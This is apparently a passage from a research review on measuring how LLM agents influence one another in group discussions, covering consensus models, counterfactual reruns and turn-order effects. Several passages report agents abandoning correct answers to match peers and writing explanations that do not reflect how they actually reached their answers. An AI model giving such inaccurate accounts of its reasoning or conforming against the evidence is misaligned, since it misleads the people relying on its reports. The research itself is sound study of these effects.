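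Goodall and colleagues analysed 3,000 artificial dialogues in which a single model wrote both speakers' lines in response to one prompt. They did not test their measure on discussions between separate agents. The average score between the two speakers was still about half a bit per token. This is a valid result about how the lines depend on one another, but because only one agent was involved, it also shows that a positive score is not evidence that one agent influenced another.

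In groups, repetition causes a different problem. Suppose B proposes a label, C endorses it in the same words, and A then adopts it. Blocking A's access to just one of these messages makes little difference, because the other is still available. B and C therefore both receive scores near zero, although A may well have taken the label from one of them. Goodall and colleagues have a companion method that separates what several sources contribute jointly from what each contributes alone, but they tested it on the premises of student essays, not on conversations. Repetition by A has a similar effect. Once A has adopted B's label and written it down, A's history predicts the label in later rounds, so B's score falls even though B's influence persists.

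The measure also depends on conditions that discussions often violate. A causal reading requires that no unobserved factor drives both speakers and that the pattern of the conversation does not change over time. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) shows how badly transfer entropy, the older statistic behind this measure, can fail when the pattern does change. The paper applies it to pairs of programs that learned simple games by trial and error in separate runs, so they never interacted. The usual significance test shuffles one program's actions in time and checks whether the real order gives a higher score than the shuffled ones. The test wrongly detected influence in 100 per cent of the pairs in one game and 99.95 per cent in the other. All the programs experimented a lot early on and less later. This shared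 drift made one program's actions informative about the other's, and shuffling destroyed the drift along with any real connection.

Shuffling only within short blocks of time, which leaves the drift intact, reduced the false alarm rates to 5.25 and 5.50 per cent, close to the 5 per cent that the test is designed to allow. These rates come from long series of simple actions, so they do not apply directly to conversations. But all five language models in the annotation experiment also drifted, sounding more assertive as the discussions continued, and an analyst who treated assertiveness as a signal passing between agents could mistake that drift for influence.

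A five-round discussion is too short for shuffling within blocks. If there are several discussions of the same question, an analyst can compare A with a copy of B from a different discussion at the same round. Those two agents never met, so their score measures how much apparent influence comes from the task and the models' common habits. Subtracting this score may also remove some real influence, because by the later rounds each agent has read its own peers, and those peers may have pushed both agents in the same direction.

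### From pairs to the whole group

Knowing how strongly each agent affects each other agent does not immediately show who determines the group's conclusion. A may influence C only through B, and an agent that persuades everyone may also be easy to persuade. The statistician Morris DeGroot's model of consensus deals with both possibilities. Each agent has an opinion expressed as a number, and in every round it replaces that number with a weighted average of all the opinions, including its own:

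$$\mathbf{x}(t+1) = W\,\mathbf{x}(t).$$

The list **x**(*t*) contains the opinions in round *t*. Each row of the table *W* contains one agent's weights, which add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three agents.

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's new opinion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B's new opinion | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C's new opinion | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the opinions are estimates of how likely a comment is to be sarcastic, with A starting at 0.90 and B and C at 0.30. After one round, A is at 0.78 and B and C are at 0.54. After two rounds, they are at about 0.73 and 0.64, and eventually all three settle at 0.70. The simple average of the starting opinions is 0.50.

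The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting ones. To find those weights, let *π*_A, *π*_B and *π*_C be the agents' shares of the final opinion. They add up to 1, and another round of averaging must leave them unchanged. A's share therefore satisfies

$$\pi_A = 0.8\,\pi_A + 0.4\,\pi_B + 0.4\,\pi_C = 0.8\,\pi_A + 0.4\,(1-\pi_A),$$

which gives *π*_A = 2/3. In the same way, *π*_B = 0.5*π*_B + 0.1(1 − *π*_B), so B's share is 1/6, and so is C's. The consensus of 0.70 is two thirds of 0.90 plus a sixth of 0.30 twice.

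A's share is larger than the 0.4 weight each peer gives it because A also gives itself a large weight. If A used the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 while B and C kept theirs, A's share would fall from two thirds to 0.4. An agent can therefore dominate a group by resisting its peers as well as by persuading them, and a list of its effects on others would not show that resistance.

With real agents, researchers have to estimate the weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five different models post short messages about a fictional person named Noah for 20 rounds, starting from assigned stances that ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A sentiment classifier, a program that scores how positive a text is, turned each message into a number. The researchers then looked for the weights that minimised

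$$\sum_t \lVert \mathbf{x}(t+1) - W\,\mathbf{x}(t)\rVert^2,$$

the total squared difference between the actual opinions and the ones that averaging would produce.

The estimated weights were very uneven. For example, DeepSeek V3's new opinions depended about 76 per cent on Qwen2.5, 24 per cent on Mistral Large and not at all on DeepSeek's own previous opinion. Solving for each model's share of the eventual consensus, as in the example with A, B and C, gives about 36 per cent for Mistral, 32 for Qwen, 16 for DeepSeek, 9 for Llama 3.3 and 7 for GPT-4o mini.

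He and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could keep returning to their initial opinions. They analysed it with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds a pull towards each agent's starting point:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+1) = S\,W\,\mathbf{x}(t) + (I-S)\,\mathbf{x}(1).$$

The table *S* contains each agent's openness to influence, from 0 to 1, and *I* is the same table with every agent fully open. In these estimates, DeepSeek gave no weight to Qwen and 66 per cent to Mistral. Three agents had no attachment to their starting opinions, GPT-4o mini had almost none, and Mistral had about 14 per cent. Under the equation, that small attachment is enough to eventually bring the whole group to Mistral's starting opinion, because the other agents have practically none. Mistral's share of the final opinion rises from about a third to nearly all of it.

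The two versions used different prompts, so some of the change may be real. Naming a leader on this evidence would still be unwise. The estimates have no margins of error, and the weights become harder to estimate as agents converge. If every agent is at 0.70, any weights that add up to 1 predict 0.70 for the next round, so only rounds with substantial disagreement help to identify the weights. He and colleagues stress that different starting stances could produce different patterns, and they describe selective responses instead of a stable hierarchy of leaders and followers.

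An experiment with known weights provides a stricter test. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) told 20 agents in their prompts how much weight to give themselves and their neighbours, then let them discuss a topic for 80 rounds. The agents usually came close to consensus, but DeGroot's model correctly predicted whether their final opinions would be for, neutral or against 32 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing.

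The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups discussing bitcoin tended to become negative even when most members began in favour, while groups discussing veganism tended to become positive. The model did predict how quickly disagreement shrank. In theory the time needed to halve it is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda_2|},$$

where *λ*₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight table, a number that describes how slowly differences fade. It is 0.4 in the example with A, B and C, so their differences shrink to 40 per cent in each round and halve in about three quarters of one. Yazici and colleagues' discussions followed the formula closely. A model of averaging can therefore describe the speed of agreement well and still be wrong about whose opinion the group will reach.

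There is also a pattern that averaging cannot produce. An average always lies between the lowest and highest of the numbers that go into it, so if three agents start by giving a diagnosis probabilities of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, none can ever go above 0.60. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that real agents do. They had groups of three diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms, with each agent reading one neighbour's answer, and the probability of the correct disease often rose above every agent's starting figure. They proposed that each agent also has a hidden anchor *b*ᵢ, a belief that its first answer did not fully express, and that it keeps moving towards:

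$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) - \alpha\sum_j \big(x_i(t)-x_j(t)\big) - \beta_i\big(x_i(t)-b_i\big).$$

The sum covers the neighbours that agent *i* reads. The number *α* sets how strongly these neighbours pull agent *i*, and *β*ᵢ sets how strongly its own anchor pulls it.

The extra term improved the fit for all three models, but adding adjustable numbers nearly always does, so Pokharel and Dantu checked whether hidden anchors estimated from some runs could predict the changes in another run. For Llama 3.1, the anchor model explained on average 44 per cent of the variation in those changes, compared with about 5 per cent for plain averaging. It did no better than averaging for Qwen3 and far worse for gpt-oss.

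Even for Llama, a rise beyond the starting range could come from peer influence rather than a private belief, because agents may become more confident when a peer agrees with them. For example, if two doctors start at even odds and independent evidence leads each to judge a diagnosis 60 per cent likely, they should consider it about 69 per cent likely once they pool their evidence. An equation in which peers can only pull agents towards the peers' numbers would attribute this kind of influence to the anchor.

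All these models also require opinions that fit on a scale, such as a stance on bitcoin or the probability of a disease. A thematic label such as "Misguided Compassion" has no obvious position between two others, and reducing it to a sentiment score would discard most of what the agents were discussing.

### Explanations that a transcript leaves open

Better embeddings and more transcripts would make these estimates more precise, but they wouldn't rule out other explanations, such as shared training. Companies train language models on overlapping text with similar methods, so agents may reach the same answer separately, even when it is wrong. Fadel and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that they agreed on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. When one agent gives such an answer and a peer gives it a round later, the transcript looks like persuasion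 even if they reached it separately.

The agents also work from the same evidence. In the compassion discussion from the annotation experiment, four of the five first labels contained "compassion" or "compassionate" before any agent had read another's label, and the obvious source is the comment itself. If the fifth agent had mentioned compassion in the next round, it might have taken the idea from its peers or from a second look at the comment. A new document given to all the agents partway through a discussion creates the same ambiguity, because it can move them in the same direction while they are reading one another's messages.

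Batra and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes need not describe how it reached its answer, so an agent's statement that a peer's argument convinced it is not proof that it did. They conclude that a transcript alone cannot establish when a peer changed an agent's decision or which part of the peer's message did so. If three agents agree, they may have made three separate judgements, or their agreement may be "one decision copied through a communication network".

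Finally, many agents change their answers just because someone asks them to reconsider. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o agents changed 37 per cent of their answers to disputed questions without seeing any peer's response. Across models given the same set of questions, the proportion ranged from 12 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. An analyst therefore cannot correct one model's transcripts with a figure measured on another. In a group of different models, the least stable agent may also look like the most easily influenced.

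## Testing influence by changing what an agent reads

Researchers can test what an agent would have said without a peer by running it again. They save the discussion just before the agent revises its answer, change something in its prompt, and let it answer from there. If the question, the agent's own earlier answer and the request to reconsider stay the same, a consistent difference between the runs must come from the change.

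### The same disagreement, run three ways

Hao and colleagues gave five copies of GPT-4o 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions in fields such as law, physics and psychology. Every copy received the same opening line describing it as an expert in various fields, so no agent had a distinct role. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions. Eight of these had no later records, which left 1,040 questions with five agents each, or 5,200 cases.

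Each agent then answered each disputed question again in three separate runs. In the reflection control, it saw the question, its own previous answer and a request to reconsider. In the answers-only run, it also saw its four peers' answers, and in the full-reasoning run, it saw both their answers and their reasoning. The wording of the request was always the same, and no prompt mentioned a majority or identified reliable peers.

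| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer in the reflection control | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those runs, but adopted a peer's after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Kept its answer in all three runs | 1,687 | 32.4% |
| Anything else | 143 | 2.8% |

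The 960 adoptions make up 29.30 per cent of the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when alone. A simple before-and-after count would have given a much higher figure for peer influence. Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' answers, but in 1,342 of these cases the same agent had also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same option.

Seeing peers' answers can also stop an agent from changing its own. In 581 cases, an agent changed its answer when working alone but kept it when it could see its peers' answers. These cases partly offset the 1,094 in which an agent changed only when it could see them, so the overall rate of change rose by just ten points, from 37 to 47 per cent. With Qwen3-Plus, the rate fell from 74 per cent alone to 48 per cent with peers' answers visible. Measuring influence as the difference between the two rates would give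 that model's peers a negative score. Counting only changes to the particular answer a peer gave is therefore a better measure than counting all changes.

Chance may account for some of the 960 adoptions. The copies ran at a temperature of zero, which is meant to minimise randomness, but still disagreed on a fifth of the questions. Hao and colleagues ran each condition once per case, so an agent that kept its answer in its only solo run might have changed it in another. They point out that a single control run can also miss real adoptions. Running each condition several times and comparing the proportions would reduce both problems.

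### Corrections, new errors and the group's vote

Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. Among the stable agents that started with a wrong answer, 49 per cent had no peer with the correct one, so they couldn't have corrected theirs by adopting a peer's answer.

An agent that started with the correct answer adopted a peer's wrong answer in 68 per cent of cases when no peer shared its answer, but in only 6 per cent when three of its four peers did. The agents were identical and had identical instructions, so much of this difference comes from which answers they happened to give first. An agent in such a group may move its peers on one question and have no effect on the next, even though the agent itself has not changed.

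Hao and colleagues tested this by constructing the peers' answers. They chose 250 questions that an agent had answered wrongly and varied how many of its four peers were correct. The agent's accuracy was 5.6 per cent with no correct peer, 14.0 with one, 61.2 with two and 89.2 with three. The first correct peer added little because it was outnumbered by three peers who agreed on a wrong answer. The second and third both added support for the correct answer and reduced support for the wrong one.

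Reading their peers' reasoning did not improve the agents' majority vote. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy was 42.17 per cent after the agents reconsidered alone and 45.87 per cent after they read their peers' answers and reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was correct 77.35 per cent of the time in both conditions. Compared with solo reflection, reading the peers' reasoning changed 107 majority decisions from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong. Full reasoning also used 57 per cent more tokens.

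### The control has to match the discussion

Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when working alone, but some of the difference may come from the questions each was given. Hao and colleagues reran each model only on questions where its own copies had disagreed. There were 337 such questions for Qwen3-Plus and 141 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 per cent when an otherwise identical prompt asked it to reconsider. If agents are asked to reconsider in the discussion but only to answer again in the control, the effect of the wording will be mistaken for peer influence.

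Length is harder to match, because adding several peers' messages makes a prompt much longer. To control for this, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, included a condition in which each agent read peers' reasoning about different problems. Their teams were ten copies of a small model, and in the other two conditions each agent read either its nine peers' solutions or nothing from its peers.

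With Qwen2.5-7B on hard arithmetic problems, the average share of agents that agreed on the most common answer was 73.0 per cent after solo reflection, 71.4 with unrelated reasoning and 83.5 in debate, so extra text alone doesn't explain the agreement. With Ministral-3-8B, extra text does explain a good part of a drop in team accuracy, which was 48.3 per cent after solo reflection, 31.3 with unrelated reasoning and 20.7 in debate. Unrelated reasoning lowered accuracy by 17 points, so it would be wrong to attribute the full 27.6-point loss in debate to the peers' arguments. The Ministral results come from 100 problems, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the loss comes from extra text and how much from the arguments.

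### Measuring a shift before the answer changes

Batra and colleagues tested which features of a message influenced the agent reading it. They used three open models, with three copies of the same model in each group, and 2,400 questions divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral values, and safety. Of these questions, 700 had no reference answer, so a changed answer could count as influence without being judged an improvement or a mistake.

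With open models, researchers can read the probability of every answer option. Let *X* be the agent's previous answer and *Y* the answer of a peer that disagrees. The adoption margin is

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

The margin is negative while the agent favours its own answer, zero when the two are equally likely and positive once it favours the peer's. If an agent gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and its peer's 0.20, the margin is log(0.20/0.60), or −1.10. If a message reverses the two probabilities, the margin becomes +1.10, a shift of 2.20. A shift of 0.69 doubles the odds of *Y* against *X*. The margin can therefore show influence too weak to change the final answer.

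The table summarises most of the interventions. Shifts are in units of the adoption margin.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes already settled before the agent reasons, in debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| The same, in reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Shift from labelling a text as the agent's own | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Shift from moving the text in the prompt | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
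| Shift from a better stated track record | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Shift from a higher stated status | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Peer influence removed by blocking attention | 80% | 132% | 117% |

The first two rows come from an experiment by Batra and colleagues on when agents settle on a new answer. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, removed everything the agent had written, and made it answer immediately after reading the prompt. On Qwen, this forced answer already matched the new answer in 65.4 per cent of the changes made in debate, but in only 22.3 per cent of those made in reflection. So in many debates, reading the peers' responses was enough to settle the answer before the agent wrote any explanation. An agent may write that it found a mistake by checking the calculation, even though it would have given the same answer without checking.

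Part of the difference between debate and reflection is unsurprising, because in debate the new answer is usually in the prompt already, while an agent thinking alone may have to work it out. The researchers also tried putting other text between the prompt and the forced answer. With neutral filler, the difference on Qwen remained about 47 percentage points. With reasoning that the model had written about another question, it shrank to 4.6 points, mostly because the figure for reflection rose from 22 to 48 per cent, while the figure for debate fell only to 53. Unrelated reasoning therefore left most of the early decisions in debate intact. It may have weakened the influence of the agent's previous answer, so that even an agent working alone moved to its new answer sooner.

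### The peer's answer and the peer's reasoning

To separate a peer's answer from its reasoning, Batra and colleagues prepared several versions of the same prompt. On Qwen, the full messages shifted the margin by 1.95, which multiplies the odds of the peer's answer by about seven. The answer alone shifted it by 0.59 and the reasoning without the final answer line by 1.31, so the reasoning accounts for

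$$\frac{1.31}{0.59+1.31} = 69\%$$

of the combined effect of the parts. On Gemma its share was 60 per cent. The parts added up to almost exactly the full effect on Qwen, but on Llama they fell short by 0.69 and on Gemma they exceeded it by 0.43, so there is no general rule for how answer and reasoning combine.

Reasoning usually reveals the answer. If a solution works its way to 595 gems, deleting the line "final answer: 595" hides very little. The 69 per cent figure therefore does not show how persuasive good arguments are.

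Hao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the argument by having one peer give the same wrong answer with different kinds of support. They used 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in 65 per cent of cases when the peer only asserted that it was correct, 78 per cent when the peer added generic text that resembled reasoning but said nothing about the problem, and 87 per cent when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. Generic text had the opposite effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, lowering its rate from 24 to 12 per cent, while the false argument raised it to 37 per cent. The false arguments were also longer than the other messages, so length may have contributed.

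### Whose text it appears to be

Swapping labels provides the strongest evidence that influence doesn't depend on wording alone. When Batra and colleagues swapped the headings above an agent's previous answer and a peer's, the odds that the agent would shift towards the text labelled as its own increased by a factor of about two on Qwen and nearly four on Gemma. An agent's last answer therefore has an advantage over its peers' answers whenever the agent reads it under its own name, so persistence may not be a sign of a goal.

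In a mixed group, this advantage can determine which agent appears more influential. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of different models label short texts, then showed each model the other's label and explanation and asked it to decide again. They scored influence from 0 to 1 by how much the peer's message raised the probability of the peer's label. In a sarcasm task, Qwen2.5-72B's influence on Llama-3.3-70B was 0.53, while Llama's influence on Qwen was 0.13.

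The researchers then removed the reader's own earlier answer from the prompt. Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53, but Llama's influence on Qwen rose to 0.76. Removing the explanations, leaving only the labels, also reversed the order, with 0.45 for Qwen's influence and 0.53 for Llama's. The models and the task stayed the same, so a claim that one model influences another more is incomplete without a description of what each had in its prompt.

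The content of an opinion can influence a model more than whether it is labelled as the model's own or a peer's. When Laustsen and colleagues exchanged the texts of Llama and gpt-oss-20b, both models gave more weight to what gpt-oss had written under either label. They tested this exchange only with this pair and only on sarcasm.

Batra and colleagues also had the prompt describe the peer as a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. They then copied the model's internal state from a run with one description into a run with another and measured how far the margin moved. Track record had a larger effect than status in all three models, although status also mattered a good deal on Gemma. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. In a discussion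 without role prompts, agents normally receive no such descriptions. But if a designer shows them each other's past scores, the agent with the best score may gain influence without writing anything different.

### Blocking access to a peer's message

Batra and colleagues' most technical intervention left the prompt unchanged and blocked attention to the messages of the peers that disagreed. They compared the result with a prompt in which neutral filler replaced those messages:

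$$\text{share removed} = \frac{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{blocked}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{filler}}}.$$

On Llama and Gemma the share was above 100 per cent, because blocking lowered the margin more than filler did. The researchers take this to mean that all the influence travelled through attention. On Qwen, blocking removed only 80 per cent. In this model, 24 of the 32 layers carry information forward in a running state that the block can't reach. This is a problem for semantic transfer entropy, the transcript measure that works by blocking attention. If the measuring model has a similar design, some of the peer's text will still affect the predictions that are supposed to exclude it.

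As a check, the researchers instead blocked an equally long stretch of the agent's own earlier response. This increased the peer's influence by 14 per cent on Qwen and 20 per cent on Gemma. An agent that can read less of its own text gives more weight to its peers' text, which fits the result from exchanging labels.

### How many independent opinions remain

To measure how much agreement is worth once agents have read one another, Batra and colleagues calculate an effective number of independent voters. Score each agent 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that all the scores have the same variance *σ*² and every pair of agents has the same correlation *ρ*. The average of three scores then has a variance of *σ*²(1 + 2*ρ*)/3, while the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. The two are equal when

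$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}.$$

Three agents count as three if there is no correlation between them, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. At a correlation of 0.4, they count as 3/1.8, or about 1.67.

After twelve rounds of debate on questions the agents had initially disputed, the effective number was between 1.02 and 1.07, depending on the model, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97. In the reflection control it was between 1.70 and 2.10, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.21 to 0.38. These figures cover only questions with a reference answer.

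The reflection control is the right comparison because agents tend to make the same mistakes even when they never exchange a message. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine language models acting as judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Comparing a debating group with the same number of independent agents would therefore attribute to the discussion dependence that existed before it began.

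Three agents that all move to the correct answer count as one, so an effective number close to one doesn't mean that discussion made the group worse. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which applies the same formula to three different models, adds that the accuracy of a majority vote depends not only on the correlation between pairs but also on how often all three are correct at once. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy and shared errors alongside the effective number. In the three-round debates, Llama groups unanimously chose a wrong answer 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8 per cent after reflection. For Qwen groups, the rates were 9.8 and 6.6 per cent.

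Much of this comes from majorities that were wrong at the start. When the initial majority in a Qwen or Llama group was wrong, debate ended with all agents supporting that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time. Without contact between agents, this happened 54 per cent of the time for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama.

The majority's advantage is smaller than it first appears. In a group that starts with a two-to-one split, the majority's answer would win two thirds of the time if each agent's first answer were equally likely to win. It actually won 73 to 83 per cent of the time. Llama's figure of 73 per cent has a margin of error that reaches down to 67, so the majority's size alone could explain nearly all of that result. Qwen and Gemma groups seem to give the majority some extra weight.

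### From copies to different models

These experiments show that peers' messages change answers. They are weaker evidence on whether one model leads another, because Hao and colleagues and Batra and colleagues both built every group from copies of a single model. Copies can differ in their first answer, the text they happen to write and how the prompt labels them, but they have no lasting difference in skill or in how readily they change their answers that could make one a leader.

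The models are also limited. Batra and colleagues used models with 8 to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and let it read its peers' responses only once. Most of the questions had a fixed list of options, which makes it easy to detect when an agent adopts another's answer but leaves out tasks in which agents can blend two answers or reword one.

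Qian's committees provide a partial check, because they combined different models and discussed opinion questions. In one test, two models rated their own earlier position after reading either a peer's argument or filler of about the same length. When both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 exchanges. The other model, Inkling, rarely changed its rating. Both models' support for their chosen option hardly changed. On questions like these, an experiment that counts only switched answers could miss most of the influence.

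### A procedure for a mixed group

The same methods can test for uneven influence between different models, such as the five in the annotation experiment. Each model should first answer every question alone, perhaps ten times, to show how much its answers vary. It should then reconsider alone for as many rounds as the discussion will last, with the same request and with its own previous answer in the same place in the prompt. Laustsen and colleagues' design is a good starting point because they repeated every run ten times and tested each pair in both directions on the same texts. However, they used repeated first answers as their baseline, which doesn't account for changes a model would make on reconsidering alone.

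The researchers save every prompt during the discussion. Afterwards they replace one peer's message at a time, keep everything else the same and have the agent that received the prompt answer again. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method of this kind, in which researchers fix the history, sample alternative messages for one agent and compare what happens next.

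Replacing a message is better than deleting the agent that wrote it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that deletion changes the input of every later agent that would have read the deleted one, so the result combines the effect of the agent's presence with the effect of what it wrote. A suitable replacement is a message supporting a different answer that the same agent wrote in another run. Substituting filler of equal length, or reasoning about an unrelated question, can show how much of the effect comes from having more to read.

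For a peer *j* and a reader *i*, the influence over *Q* questions is then

$$I_{j\to i} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\Big[P_q(i \text{ answers } y_j \mid j\text{'s message}) - P_q(i \text{ answers } y_j \mid \text{replacement})\Big],$$

where *y*ⱼ is the answer that *j* gave. The difference between *I* from *j* to *i* and *I* from *i* to *j* measures the asymmetry. The reflection control plays a separate part, because it shows how much all the peers together add to what the reader would have done anyway. Where two peers wrote nearly the same thing, the researchers should also replace both messages at once.

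Researchers should also rotate the agents' names and positions. If Gemma's label seems influential, swapping the names on Gemma's and Mistral's labels in the prompt can show whether the influence comes from the text or the name. Rotating the speaking order controls for any influence an agent gains by going first.

Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence, so the margin of error has to treat the question as the unit. The formula for effective voters shows how much this matters. Ten answers to the same question with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent ones. A thousand answers to a hundred questions would then be worth about 180. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a corrected standard error,

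$$SE = \sqrt{SE_0^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{q}\sum_{a<b} d_{qa}\,d_{qb}},$$

where *SE*₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of scores, and *d* with the subscripts *q* and *a* is how far answer *a* to question *q* scores above or below the overall average. The sum takes in every pair of answers to the same question once. The extra term grows when answers to the same question tend to be above or below average together. *evalci* (2026), a software library, reaches the same end by drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers, and recalculating the result many times. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters here because five agents form ten pairs and one of them could look uneven by chance.

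Thematic labels need an additional step, because an agent may adopt a peer's idea in different words. Human coders who don't know which run a label came from could judge whether it means the same as the peer's.

The procedure is feasible. For a single round of discussion, each of the five models would answer under six conditions: with all its peers' messages intact, with each of the four peers' messages replaced in turn, and alone. With ten repetitions and 500 comments, that is 150,000 outputs, plus 25,000 standalone answers, compared with 125,000 outputs in the original annotation experiment.

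## Turn order and who speaks first

Agents that take turns do not start on equal terms. The first speaker writes without having read a peer, and every later message depends on what came before it. This can make influence uneven even between two copies of one model. Suppose that A and B begin with different answers, that A speaks first, and that each agent, at every turn after reading its peer, adopts the peer's answer with probability *y*. B has the first opportunity to yield. If B keeps its answer, A has the next one, and so on until one of them gives way. The probability that A's answer wins is

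$$y + (1-y)^2y + (1-y)^4y + \dots = \frac{1}{2-y}.$$

If two identical agents each yield 40 per cent of the time, the first speaker wins 62.5 per cent of the disagreements. If they yield 5 per cent of the time, it wins only 51 per cent. Agents in Qian's committees seldom changed their chosen option, and forcing a peer to object raised the rate at which they did so only from 6.4 to 7.7 per cent. Turn order has little effect on who wins when agents yield this rarely.

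### The same models in two orders

Xu and colleagues ran their teams of one stronger and two weaker agents in two orders, with the stronger agent speaking either first or last. They built ten teams from seven models and gave each team 798 questions from four multiple-choice tests. The models, questions and prompts were the same in both orders. Every agent had the same instruction to act as an expert, so no agent had a distinct role.

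The first five rows of the table show how often the stronger model's standalone answer prevailed in the disagreements that the researchers scored.

| | Stronger agent first | Stronger agent last |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.21% | 63.15% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 74.75% | 53.63% |
| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 81.06% | 45.23% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.35% | 73.32% |
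| Accuracy of the team's answers | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The stronger agent had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of team and test, and accuracy was higher in 30 of them. Accuracy changed much less than influence, partly because it makes no difference whose answer is chosen when both are wrong. The stronger models averaged 62.32 per cent working alone, which was lower than the teams' accuracy in either order, so the weaker agents contributed something useful.

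Skill can partly make up for a late turn. On average, the stronger model's standalone accuracy was about 21 points above the weaker model's, and at that gap speaking first added 21 points of influence. Each additional point of accuracy gap reduced this benefit by about 0.39 points. By this estimate, speaking first adds about 25 points of influence for a model 10 points more accurate than its peers, but only about 14 for one 40 points more accurate.

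The 21-point effect may not come entirely from speaking first. An agent that speaks last in these teams has also read messages from two peers, who often agree, so it may be yielding to a majority. Xu and colleagues did not test the stronger agent in the middle position, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

Debates between two agents avoid this problem. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, assigned agents opposite sides of a controversial question and told each to convince the other. The agent that spoke first won 58 to 69 per cent of the debates, depending on the model and the side. First speakers did better on both sides, so the side they defended cannot explain the advantage.

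The advantage is larger than the formula above would predict. Debates without abusive language lasted between 7.7 and 9.5 arguments on average, depending on the model. At a constant yielding rate, the first speaker would win only about 54 per cent of debates of that length. Either the rate was far from constant or the opening argument had an effect of its own. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information received. However, their agents had personas and sides to defend, and may have behaved differently from agents looking for an answer together.

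### How an answer can disappear

Xu and colleagues asked models how engineers select the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to its shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct answer, the diameter of the shaft, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the thickness of the key. When two Flash-Lite agents spoke first, Flash adopted their answer in its first message. All three agents then kept the wrong answer for four rounds.

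The transcript of that discussion contains no disagreement. Flash's own answer appears only in a separate run, so a researcher who counted changes of answer within the discussion would find no influence. If Flash had spoken first, its answer would have been in the prompt when the other two wrote.

If the last speaker loses influence because it yields early, an agent that yields less should keep more influence. Xu and colleagues tested this by giving some agents a personality prompt, always with the stronger agent speaking last. The table shows changes in percentage points relative to the same speaking order without personality prompts.

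| Personality prompt | Stronger agent's influence | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Stronger agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weaker agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weaker agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Stronger agent less agreeable, weaker agents more | +12.60 | +0.80 |

Influence moved towards the less agreeable side every time. In the question about keys, a less agreeable Flash kept the shaft diameter and criticised its peers' reasoning, and both peers adopted its answer in the second round. Making the stronger agent less agreeable recovered a little under half of the influence it lost by speaking last. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well gave the stronger agent still more influence but lowered accuracy, perhaps because they gave up some good answers.

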